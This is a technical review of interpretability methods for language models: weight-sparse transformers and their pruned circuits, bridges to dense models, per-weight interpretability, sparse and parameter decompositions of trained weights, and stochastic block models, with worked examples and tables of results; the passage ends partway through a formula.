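Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. For example, it must close a string with a single or a double quote, or follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string. For each task they trained a mask of step gates, one per node, where a closed gate fixes its node at its mean value over the training data. The same mask applies to all prompts and token positions. Training minimises the task's cross-entropy plus a penalty for each open gate. A final search finds the number of nodes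 at which the loss is 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Two steps help the circuits reach that target. The researchers fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores before measuring the loss, though they aren't sure this is principled. They also tune the search settings with 256 pruning runs for each model and task, or more than 5,000 runs per model.

Mean ablation affects what the circuits contain. In the set-or-string task, the two prompts of a pair use the same variable name and differ only in what the code assigns to it. If deleted nodes took their values from the other prompt, as in Edge Pruning, they would still supply the right name, and the search could drop the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name as well. It is still a lenient test, since circuits did much worse in early experiments when deleted nodes could take any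 value from the training data.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

When a sparse and a dense model predict Python equally well, the sparse model's circuits have roughly 16 times fewer edges on average. The gap holds over a wide range of target losses. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact model badly damages performance on the task, so those nodes are necessary for doing it well.

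Part of the factor of 16 comes from counting edges. The mask chooses nodes, and every nonzero weight between two chosen nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model, 50 neurons that read from 50 channels have 2,500 edges, even if most of them matter little, whereas in a sparse model they may have a few dozen. Counting nodes would be a fairer test. Drori (2026) did this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models too, but questions whether pruning recovers what the models actually compute.

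Removing more weights from a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider model allows more choices of where to place the nonzero weights, since specifying their positions takes about $L_0 \log N$ bits for $L_0$ nonzero weights among $N$. It also has fewer nonzero weights per neuron. The models in this comparison have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights.

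Training longer on more data improves the model's predictions but generally makes its circuits larger. Small circuits may therefore be due partly to undertraining, and training the same model for longer could make it harder to interpret.

Circuit size also conflicts with another measure of readability. If a node only signals whether a concept is present, its activation should be replaceable with one of two fixed values. Models with more nonzero weights tend to do better on this test, although the results are noisy. Some nodes that fail it are still easy to understand. For example, one node in the bracket circuit below has three levels, for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

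### How a sparse model closes a string

The published diagrams show the method at its best, because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they explain in detail for their apparent simplicity. Each took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing by hand nodes that pruning had left in. In the scaling comparison, the average circuit has between about 500 and 4,000 edges.

The simplest closes a string that began with `("` or `('`, each of which is a single token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

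| Edges | From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 207 | Neuron 863 | Detect a double quote |
| 1 | Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | Detect a single quote |
| 2 | Both neurons | Channel 985 | Mark any opening quote |
| 2 | Both neurons | Channel 460 | Positive for double, negative for single |
| 1 | Channel 985 | Key of head 82 | Make the quote easy to find |
| 1 | Channel 460 | Value of head 82 | Supply the type of quote |
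| 1 | Value of head 82 | Channel 83 | Carry the type to the output |

The neurons are in the first MLP and the head is in layer 10. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) counts five residual channels. Channels 460 and 985 each appear as two nodes, because one component writes to them and another reads from them, so the five channels account for seven nodes. The other five nodes are the two neurons and the head's query, key and value.

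The query at the last token is nearly constant. If $D_j$ is the value of channel 985 at token $j$ and $T_j$ the value of channel 460, the head's output is roughly

$$\sum_j \alpha_j T_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{cD_j}}{\sum_m e^{cD_m}},$$

with $c$ a positive constant. Attention concentrates on the opening quote, where $D_j$ is large, and brings back $T_j$. A positive result favours the double quote and a negative one the single quote. Suppose the quote has an attention score of 8 and 49 other tokens have scores of 0. The quote then receives 98% of the attention.

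Treating the query as constant is a good approximation even outside the task. Fixing it at one value on all the training data raises the loss by $2.6\times10^{-5}$ per token, while zeroing it raises the loss by $1.47\times10^{-4}$, so a constant query misses about 18% of the query's effect on general code.

Together, the two neurons, the query-key channel, and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that someone could trace the circuit from the weights without knowing the task. But the circuit doesn't explain the other 32 edges. Only some of the circuit's nodes respond to exactly one concept across the whole training distribution.

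### Counting brackets, and losing count

In a second task, the model has to end a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 sums them into one value channel. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to every token and its output is an average. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens and a signal $v$ for each bracket, the model's measure of depth is

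$$\text{depth} \approx \frac{v\,b}{n}.$$

A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. By default, it attends to a strong attention sink. Its attention moves to the brackets only when the depth is large enough, and the head then writes a signal for `]]`.

The formula shows how to fool the model. With $v = 1$, a threshold of 0.03 and a context of 40 tokens, a flat list has depth $1/40 = 0.025$ and a nested list has depth $2/40 = 0.05$, so the model closes both correctly. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the flat list raises its depth to 0.05 and should produce a wrong `]]`. If the nested list grows until the context has 80 tokens, its depth falls to 0.025 and the model should incorrectly answer `]`.

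Gao and colleagues found both failures in the real model. On nested lists of up to about 70 elements, the depth signal fades as the list grows, and the unpruned model eventually gives the wrong answer. This supports the explanation better than a low task loss does, because the explanation predicted the model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. They may average over the context in the same way, but a model could fail on long lists for other reasons, so the shared failure is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

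This circuit is more complicated than its diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The six channels described have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges between them, and the researchers rescaled two nodes by hand to make up for parts they judged redundant. They checked one of these parts by replacing a layer-3 output with a linear function of the layer-2 signal. This raised the loss by $7\times10^{-4}$ per token, compared with $4\times10^{-3}$ when the output was zeroed, so most but not all of it was redundant.

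The explanation of the third circuit, which tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string, is only partial. One head copies the name `current` onto the token that holds the initial value. When `current` appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it.

### Bridges to a dense model

All these circuits belong to models that nobody would deploy. To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which maps the dense model's residual stream $h_i^{\mathrm d}$ to the sparse model's $h_i^{\mathrm s}$, and a decoder $g_i$, which maps back. The first loss asks for accurate translation:

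$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\mathrm d}),\,h_i^{\mathrm s}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\mathrm s}),\,h_i^{\mathrm d}\big),$$

where NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target. Two further losses apply to hybrid networks. In one kind, the dense model processes the input up to some block, the encoder translates, and the sparse model finishes. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both should reproduce the dense model's predictions. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, and training covers only those that switch once.

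The researchers then choose a node in a sparse circuit, take the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, and send that difference through the bridge into the dense model. They report two such tests, both on the same four-layer dense model. In the first, setting a quote-type channel to its single-quote value makes the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the second, they change a channel that marks lines that start with words such as `while` and end in a colon. On a line ending in `return True`, this makes the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect is weaker.

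The tests show that the dense model responds to these two directions as expected. They don't establish that it has the same circuit, because the bridges tie the models together only at the boundaries between blocks, and inside a block the two models can compute the same result differently. A simple classifier trained on the dense model's activations might also have found a direction for quote type. Two hand-picked channels are too few to show how far the match between the models extends.

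### Can single weights be explained?

If weight-sparse training works as hoped, a reader should be able to explain a weight without first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this on weights sampled from MLP layers. It uses the raw weights, so there is no learned factorisation that could impose a structure of its own.

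They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and give those passages to a language model. It writes up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. With $\mathrm{CE}_0$ the loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored where $f$ applies,

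$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

The inverse score is calculated in the same way as recovery, but with the weight restored only where the rule does *not* apply. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75, has an inverse score of at most 0.25, and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A random rule that applied to half the tokens would fail because it would score about 0.5 on both measures.

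The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that pass. To pass in the last column, a weight must have a reliably high average score over ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
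| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse one has an interpretable share about six times as high and far fewer weights to explain. About 2% of its weights are nonzero, so about 18 of every 1,000 positions in its matrices hold unexplained weights, compared with about 985 in the dense model.

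Weights in a dense model usually have smaller effects, which are harder to measure, but the sparse models also do better when the comparison is limited to weights with effects of similar size. Using a different language model to write the rules changes the rates by up to 30 percentage points but doesn't change the ranking of the four models.

The method gives some independent support for the string-closing circuit. The edges from channel 207 to neuron 863 and from channel 205 to neuron 2790 score 0.99 and 0.98. In the same model, another neuron that seems to simply detect digits has nine input weights, and the rules separate numbers with one, two and three digits.

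Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights still fail the strict test. Some may fail because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit matters when a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The Python model was tested on a public collection of code, where its loss is 2.34. Sparse models of this kind reach roughly 0.9 to 1.3 on their own training data, well below that, so the 15% figure may not hold for code closer to the model's training data.

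### What it costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose cores that can handle scattered weights perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose cores are the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

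Training still involves dense computation. Working out which zeroed weights should return requires multiplying two dense matrices, the optimiser keeps dense running averages for every weight, and the network itself starts dense. The researchers didn't adapt their training code to use sparse operations, so efficiency could improve, but they expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. For other kinds of sparsity, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports specialised code that makes training a sparse model with two billion parameters 21.9% more efficient, which is useful but small compared with a factor of 100.

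The other limit is size, since Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Nobody seems to have published a larger weight-sparse model with readable circuits since then, and Barez and colleagues still describe the problem as open in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the existing models. The team hopes to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train bridged models on one narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, so that there is less to explain.

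Sparse activations may produce readable neurons with fewer resources than sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories and left the weights dense. In their main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at each token. Predictions of when these neurons would fire, based on a language model's descriptions of them, were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without raising the loss requires only about 2.3 times the width.

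On 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, with a median of 12 neurons over the set. Each of these circuits has to explain only one prompt, while a mask from Gao and colleagues has to work for every prompt in its task. Each neuron also has a dense row of input weights, so the nodes may be easy to name while the weight graph between them remains as hard to interpret as before.

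## Can dense weights be rewritten as sparse parts after training?

Gao and colleagues get sparse weights by training a new model, which leaves existing models dense. Rewriting each weight matrix of a trained network as a sum of simple parts would take less compute. Any matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so a method needs a rule for choosing one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for parts that contain few weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for parts that are rarely needed, so that a small share of them can account for the output on any one input.

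### Why a singular value decomposition isn't enough

The standard way to split a matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD), $W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each term reads its input along one direction and writes along another, and the directions of different terms are at right angles. The sum is exact, and computing it requires no data. According to Yan and colleagues, the NaNA method uses these terms as circuit units and ranks them by how much they support a chosen next token. A few of the top-ranked terms can recover the prediction.

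A circuit with few terms can still have many edges, because singular vectors are usually dense. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that maps an MLP's neurons back to the residual stream is 3,072 by 768, so each term has 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 edges, and ten terms have 38,400.

A small matrix shows the problem. Its rows are inputs and its columns are outputs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&1\\2&2&1&1\\1&1&2&2\\1&1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

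The SVD has two terms. One puts 1.5 in every cell, and the other adds or subtracts 0.5. Both read all four inputs and write to all four outputs, which makes 8 edges each and 16 in total, as many as $W$ has entries. But $W$ is also the product of two sparser matrices:

$$W=AB=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&1\\1&1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of $A$, with the matching row of $B$, is a unit with two read edges and four write edges, so the two units have 12 edges in total. Suppose inputs 3 and 4 stay constant on some task. Then only the first unit varies, so the circuit has 6 edges. With the SVD, both terms vary, so the circuit has 16 edges.

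### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Real matrices rarely have an exact sparse factorisation, so Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) settles for an approximate one. With $h$ an input to the matrix, written as a row, and $K$ the number of nonzero entries allowed, it solves

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW-hAB\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A\|_0+\|B\|_0\le K .$$

Since $\|hE\|_2^2=\mathrm{tr}(E^\top h^\top h\,E)$ for any matrix $E$, the average error is

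$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(W-AB)^\top G\,(W-AB)\big],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[h^\top h].$$

(The paper leaves out the trace, but without it the error would be a matrix instead of a number.) $G$ records which input directions the network uses. If input 4 in the small example were always zero, its row and column of $G$ would be zero too, and the factors could get the last row of $W$ wrong without increasing the error.

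Yan and colleagues take their solver from Double Sparse Factorization, a method that Boža and Macko published in 2025 for compressing networks. It updates $A$ with $B$ fixed, then $B$ with $A$ fixed, and repeats. Each update uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the factor. To update $A$, it cycles through

$$X\leftarrow\arg\min_X\ \mathrm{error}(XB)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|X-Z+U\|_F^2,\qquad Z\leftarrow\mathrm{Top}_{K_A}(X+U),\qquad U\leftarrow U+X-Z .$$

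The solver fits $X$ to the data without applying the budget. $Z$ meets the budget by keeping only the $K_A$ largest entries, and $U$ accumulates the difference between $X$ and $Z$, which pulls $X$ towards a sparse solution. After 40 alternations for GPT-2 or 8 for the larger models, the solver fixes the positions of the nonzero entries and refits the values of one factor. As *Addition is almost all you need* (2025) points out about a closely related method, ADMM provably converges only on convex problems, and a limit on nonzero entries isn't convex, so the result may be good but isn't guaranteed to be the best.

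The starting point may also matter. The solver initializes the square factor as the identity matrix and the other factor as a pruned, rescaled copy of $W$, so each of the 768 units for the GPT-2 matrix begins as a single output channel.

The units are much less sparse than those in the small example. At 50% sparsity, where $A$ and $B$ together have half as many nonzero entries as $W$, the paper's settings imply that the average unit reads from 1,344 of the 3,072 neurons and writes to 192 of the 768 channels. At 75% sparsity, it reads from 576 neurons and writes to 192 channels. Units of this size are too large to check by hand, unlike the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues.

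### Replacing one matrix

Yan and colleagues first replaced one middle-layer MLP matrix in each of five models. They compared SWD with transcoders of two widths and with a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, trying to keep the cross-entropy losses within 0.001 of each other. The table shows how much text each method needed and the resulting change in loss.

| Model | SWD, tokens | SWD, change in loss | Transcoders, tokens | Transcoders, change in loss |
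|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 2.05 million | 0.0005 to 0.0010 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 25.2 million | 0.0017 to 0.0020 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 0.0007 | 25.2 to 33.6 million | −0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.0007 | 25.2 million | 0.0012 to 0.0015 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | −0.0004 | 67.1 to 134 million | 0.0004 to 0.0007 |

SWD needs less than 1% of the transcoders' data in every row. However, token counts don't measure computation, and the solver works through its small sample many times. The match is slightly too loose for the wider transcoder on the 27-billion-parameter model.

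To find circuits, they ranked each method's units by

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ z_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)\right],$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's activation and $g$ is the margin between right and wrong answers. They then tested the top $k$ units for sufficiency and necessity with mean ablation. The tasks were Mary-and-John, greater-than, choosing a pronoun, and completing the documentation of a Python function, with greater-than left out for the Qwen models. SWD generally reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges than the other methods.

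Most of these counts appear only as curves, but the text gives one exact pair, from a repeat of the greater-than test with zero ablation. SWD needed 12,303 edges to keep the full margin, and a transcoder needed 184,320, about 15 times as many. The SWD factorisation was the 75% sparse one, which raises the loss by 0.0083, so the two replacements weren't equally accurate.

SWD's advantage comes from needing roughly a third as many units and having a fifth as many edges in each. A transcoder feature has dense read and write vectors, with 3,840 edges in total, so 184,320 edges is exactly 48 features. An SWD unit at this sparsity averages 768 edges, so 12,303 edges is about 16 units. The fivefold difference in edges per unit is partly due to how edges are counted, because every nonzero transcoder weight counts as an edge, however small, and the transcoder was not trained to make its weights sparse.

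The single-matrix test also uses transcoders in an unusual way, since they normally replace a whole MLP. When Yan and colleagues used them to replace a whole MLP in GPT-2, SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several of the comparisons of sufficiency and number of units.

### Dense factors, no data, and the whole model

Yan and colleagues tested whether other factorisations would do as well by factoring the GPT-2 matrix exactly in two other ways, with the SVD and with a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, using $W=(WQ^\top)Q$. Both needed more edges than SWD, partly because every dense unit has 3,840 edges. The number of units is a fairer measure. By that measure, the dense factors were competitive on Mary-and-John and on the easier documentation targets, but SWD needed fewer units in most other cases. The sparse factors therefore seem to concentrate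 a task in fewer units, but this advantage is less consistent than their advantage in edge counts.

SWD also works without any text if $G$ is set to the identity matrix, which makes the solver approximate the weights themselves. At 75% sparsity, this zero-data version had a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations, but the fitted version raised the loss less at high sparsity. The zero-data factors still gave usable circuits. At 37.5% sparsity, three of the 768 units kept 96% of the margin on the documentation task.

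That last result is weak evidence about the units, because only one matrix in the network has changed and the rest of the model runs as usual. If three units are enough, the matrix may contribute little to the task beyond its average output, and a circuit with no units at all might have scored nearly as well, so testing whether the units are necessary is more informative here.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small is harder because the errors accumulate. The factors kept 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the original number, and the loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the nonzero values without adding or removing edges, and the loss fell to 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with almost the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.88 billion for the sparse model, but SWD's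 count leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

The two models' circuits were about the same size on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On the other two tasks, ablating the sparse model's units hardly lowered the margin, or even raised it. This is a poor test of what Gao and colleagues proposed, because the sparse model kept nearly a third of its weights, far more than their sparsest models did. It also had no activation sparsity, its training stopped 58% of the way through the schedule, and the search considered only its MLP channels.

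There is little evidence so far that people can interpret the units. For the greater-than task, a language model labelled six highly ranked units based on the passages that activated them most, and four of the labels concerned numbers or quantities. The passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and many of those quoted are about lobsters, so the unit labelled "species/name" might have received a different label with other text.

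### Parts that are rarely needed

Parameter decomposition starts from the idea that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the network's full parameter vector into components of the same length that add up to it. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, training activates only the components with the highest attribution scores across a batch. The method takes a lot of memory because every component is as large as the model. The attributions also rely on the output changing roughly linearly with the parameters.

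*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) needs less compute than the earlier method and is less sensitive to hyperparameters. Each part belongs to a single matrix and is rank-one, like a term of an SVD. A second network learns from random partial ablations to predict which parts are needed.

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), extends this to a small language model. It writes each matrix as

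$$W^l=\sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top+\Delta^l ,$$

where the remainder $\Delta^l$ makes the sum exact. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition. At every token, a separate transformer gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the part by a mask value anywhere between $g$ and 1, while the remainder, whose importance is always zero, can take any value between 0 and 1. The objective is

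$$\tfrac12 D_{\text{adv}}+\tfrac12 D_{\text{rand}}+\lambda_1\sum g^p+\lambda_2\sum g^p\log_2(1+N_c)+\lambda_3\|\Delta\|_F^2 ,$$

with the two middle sums averaged over tokens. $D_{\text{rand}}$ and $D_{\text{adv}}$ are the KL divergences from the original model's predictions when the masks are random and when an optimiser chooses them to do as much damage as possible. The third term keeps the number of important parts low. In the fourth, $N_c$ is roughly the number of tokens in the batch that need part $c$. This term discourages a part from combining two mechanisms that operate on different inputs. The last term keeps the remainder small.

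VPD uses a range of masks to detect parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together would classify both as unimportant. VPD also tries removing one without the other, which changes the output by 5, so both have to count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and an average of 205 were needed per token. When they varied the number available from half to four times 38,912, the number used hardly changed, whereas transcoders used more features when more were available. This is some evidence that the network determines the number of parts. There is no comparable evidence for SWD, because its users choose the number of units and edges.

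The parts also span attention heads. One query part and one key part in the second layer together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two parts destroys that attention in all of those heads. A circuit search that treats heads as nodes would split this mechanism across several nodes.

The reconstruction is worse when each part is scaled by its importance. The original model's loss is 2.71, and the parts without the remainder reach 2.72. With scaling, the loss is 2.99, which the original model passed after about 9% of its training compute. The parts judged unimportant therefore together still affect the loss.

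The parts are also dense vectors. An average token's 205 parts contain between 315,000 and 787,000 weights, depending on how many of the parts belong to MLPs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, claims that VPD's parts become uninterpretable in larger models and are poor targets for editing.

### Was the comparison fair to VPD?

Yan and colleagues tested two versions of VPD. They left the version that matches the model's final output out of the circuit tests because its loss was still too high after 1.6 billion tokens on GPT-2. The version they used is trained to reproduce the output of the replaced matrix with each part scaled by its importance, with a penalty on importance. As described, it has no random or adversarial masks.

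Bushnaq and colleagues say that good reconstruction under this kind of scaling is trivial to achieve by training for it, and wouldn't show that the parts capture the model's computation. The comparison therefore drops the feature that is meant to keep VPD's parts faithful. Requiring a match in loss also put the original version at a disadvantage, because VPD reproduces the original matrix exactly when its remainder is included and all masks are set to 1. It could therefore have started the circuit tests with no error.

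The edge count also favours SWD, because SWD limits the number of edges directly and VPD doesn't try to. On the largest model, VPD's loss also differed from SWD's by 0.0023, more than twice the tolerance. Leaving the network that predicts importance out of the count did help VPD. The experiments support SWD as a quick way to get an accurate replacement with fewer edges, but they don't show which method's parts are closer to the mechanisms of the original network.

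### What does a low replacement error show?

A low error means that ablations are run on a model that behaves like the original on average. But a rise of 0.0009 in the average loss could come from tiny errors on every token or from an error of 0.9 on one token in a thousand, and a rare behaviour could depend on those tokens.

Low error doesn't identify the units either. The random factorisation of the GPT-2 matrix changed the loss by only a few millionths, and nobody would call its units mechanisms. Sparsity narrows the choice, but not necessarily to one answer. The small matrix from earlier has another factorisation with 12 edges:

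$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\\1&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every unit is now connected to every input. On the task where inputs 3 and 4 stay constant, the first factorisation gives a circuit of one unit, while this one needs both units. Both factorisations have zero error and the same number of edges, so we can't use either measure to tell which circuit is right. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units may depend on the objective, the calibration text, the starting point and the edge budget. One could check this directly by factoring the same matrix several times and seeing which units recur.

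Fine-tuning can make the sparse model differ even more from the original. The full-model version of SWD trained its nonzero values to predict text, with no loss term to keep it close to GPT-2. Like the models retrained for sparse attention, it may therefore compute some things differently from the original.

Yan and colleagues ran one test on the original weights. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", they used one unit's read direction to edit GPT-2's own matrix. The edit raised the margin between "down" and "left" by 0.22, from 3.26. It had smaller side effects on seven unrelated prompts than edits of similar effect made with a random unit or a standard fine-tuning method. An edit that used the prompt's own activation as its read direction did better still. So the unit responds to this prompt fairly selectively, but the edit doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the unit to find opposites. A more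 informative test would be to subtract a whole SWD circuit's contribution from the original matrix and check whether the behaviour disappears.

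## How do block models describe a network, and can they be fitted to a layered one?

Learned masks and sparse factorisations shrink a graph but can still leave a thousand edges, too many to check one by one. A researcher can also simplify a graph without removing anything, by grouping nodes that connect in similar ways and describing only the connections between groups. A stochastic block model (SBM) estimates these groups from the graph itself.

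### The likelihood of a grouping

An SBM is a random-graph model in which the chance of an edge depends only on the groups of its two nodes. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, write the probability of a graph together with a grouping as

$$P(A,g)=\prod_{i<j} p_{g_ig_j}^{A_{ij}}\,(1-p_{g_ig_j})^{1-A_{ij}}\;\prod_i n_{g_i}.$$

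Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, $g_i$ is the group of node $i$, $p_{ab}$ is the chance of an edge between a node in group $a$ and one in group $b$, and $n_a$ is the expected share of nodes in group $a$. In a directed graph, the first product runs over ordered pairs, and $p_{ab}$ can differ from $p_{ba}$.

Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and one edge joins node 3 to node 4. The graph has 7 edges among 15 pairs of nodes. The table compares two groupings, with each $p$ set to the share of pairs that have an edge.

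| Grouping | Edges in first group | Edges in second group | Edges between groups | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 0.043 |
| {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 9 | 0.000045 |

The first likelihood is $1^3\cdot 1^3\cdot\tfrac19\left(\tfrac89\right)^8$, and the second is $\left[\tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\right]^2\left(\tfrac59\right)^5\left(\tfrac49\right)^4$. Both groupings have three nodes per group, so the factors $n_{g_i}$ don't affect the comparison. The graph is about 950 times as likely under the first grouping as under the second. The second likelihood is hardly higher than the 0.000032 for a single group.

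The formula doesn't require more edges within groups than between them. Decelle and colleagues give the example of a food web, where predators can form a group because they eat similar prey, even though they don't eat each other.

### Weights, hubs and overlapping groups

In a basic SBM an edge is either present or absent, so a researcher with a weight graph has to choose a threshold first. Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset (2013), in *Adapting the Stochastic Block Model to Edge-Weighted Networks*, avoid the threshold by giving each pair of groups its own distribution of weights, for example a normal distribution with its own mean and variance:

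$$P(A\mid g,\theta)=\prod_{i<j} f\big(A_{ij}\mid\theta_{g_ig_j}\big).$$

In one of their examples, the weights average 35 between one pair of groups and 65 between another, and the threshold is 50. With a standard deviation of 5, the threshold separates the two almost perfectly. With a standard deviation of 50, the weights have a 38% chance of exceeding the threshold in the first pair and 62% in the second, and an SBM fitted to the thresholded graph typically merges the groups. In simulated dense graphs with five groups, the weighted model was the only method they tried that recovered the groups correctly. Thresholding a neural network's weights by absolute value also discards their signs, so weights of 3 and −3 are treated as the same.

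The algorithm may stop at a local optimum, and its running time is proportional to the square of the number of nodes. This running time is not a problem for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the model's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs.

The plain model also has trouble with hubs. Decelle and colleagues fitted it to a well-known network of 34 karate club members and 78 friendships. Depending on the starting values, the fit either divided the club into two nearly equal groups with most friendships inside them or separated about five well-connected members from everyone else. The degree-corrected version, which Karrer and Newman introduced in 2011, gives each node $i$ its own factor $\theta_i$, so that the expected number of edges between $i$ and $j$ is $\theta_i\theta_j\,\omega_{g_ig_j}$. A hub and a poorly connected node can then share a group if they divide their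 edges among the groups in the same proportions. Attention graphs would need a similar correction, because an attention sink receives edges from almost every position.

In the mixed-membership version, a node can belong to several groups. If $Y_i$ lists the memberships of node $i$, $Z_j$ those of node $j$, and $B$ the connection rates between groups, the probability of an edge is $Y_iBZ_j^\top$. Suppose nodes in the same group connect with probability 0.8 and nodes in different groups with probability 0.1. A node that belongs half to each of two groups then connects to a full member of either with probability 0.45. Mixed membership fits superposition better than strict grouping, since one neuron may help represent several features.

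### How many groups?

Adding groups never lowers the best likelihood. If each of the six nodes has its own group, every $p$ is 0 or 1 and the likelihood is 1, but the model is just a copy of the graph. Decelle and colleagues choose the number of groups at which the fit stops improving. This works on SBM-generated graphs, but they found that on real networks the fit generally keeps improving as groups are added.

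The usual solution is minimum description length, which selects the grouping that lets us write down the graph in the fewest bits, including the bits for the grouping itself. *Local network growth* (2026) gives the total as

$$\Sigma=-\log_2P(A\mid e,b)-\log_2P(e,b),$$

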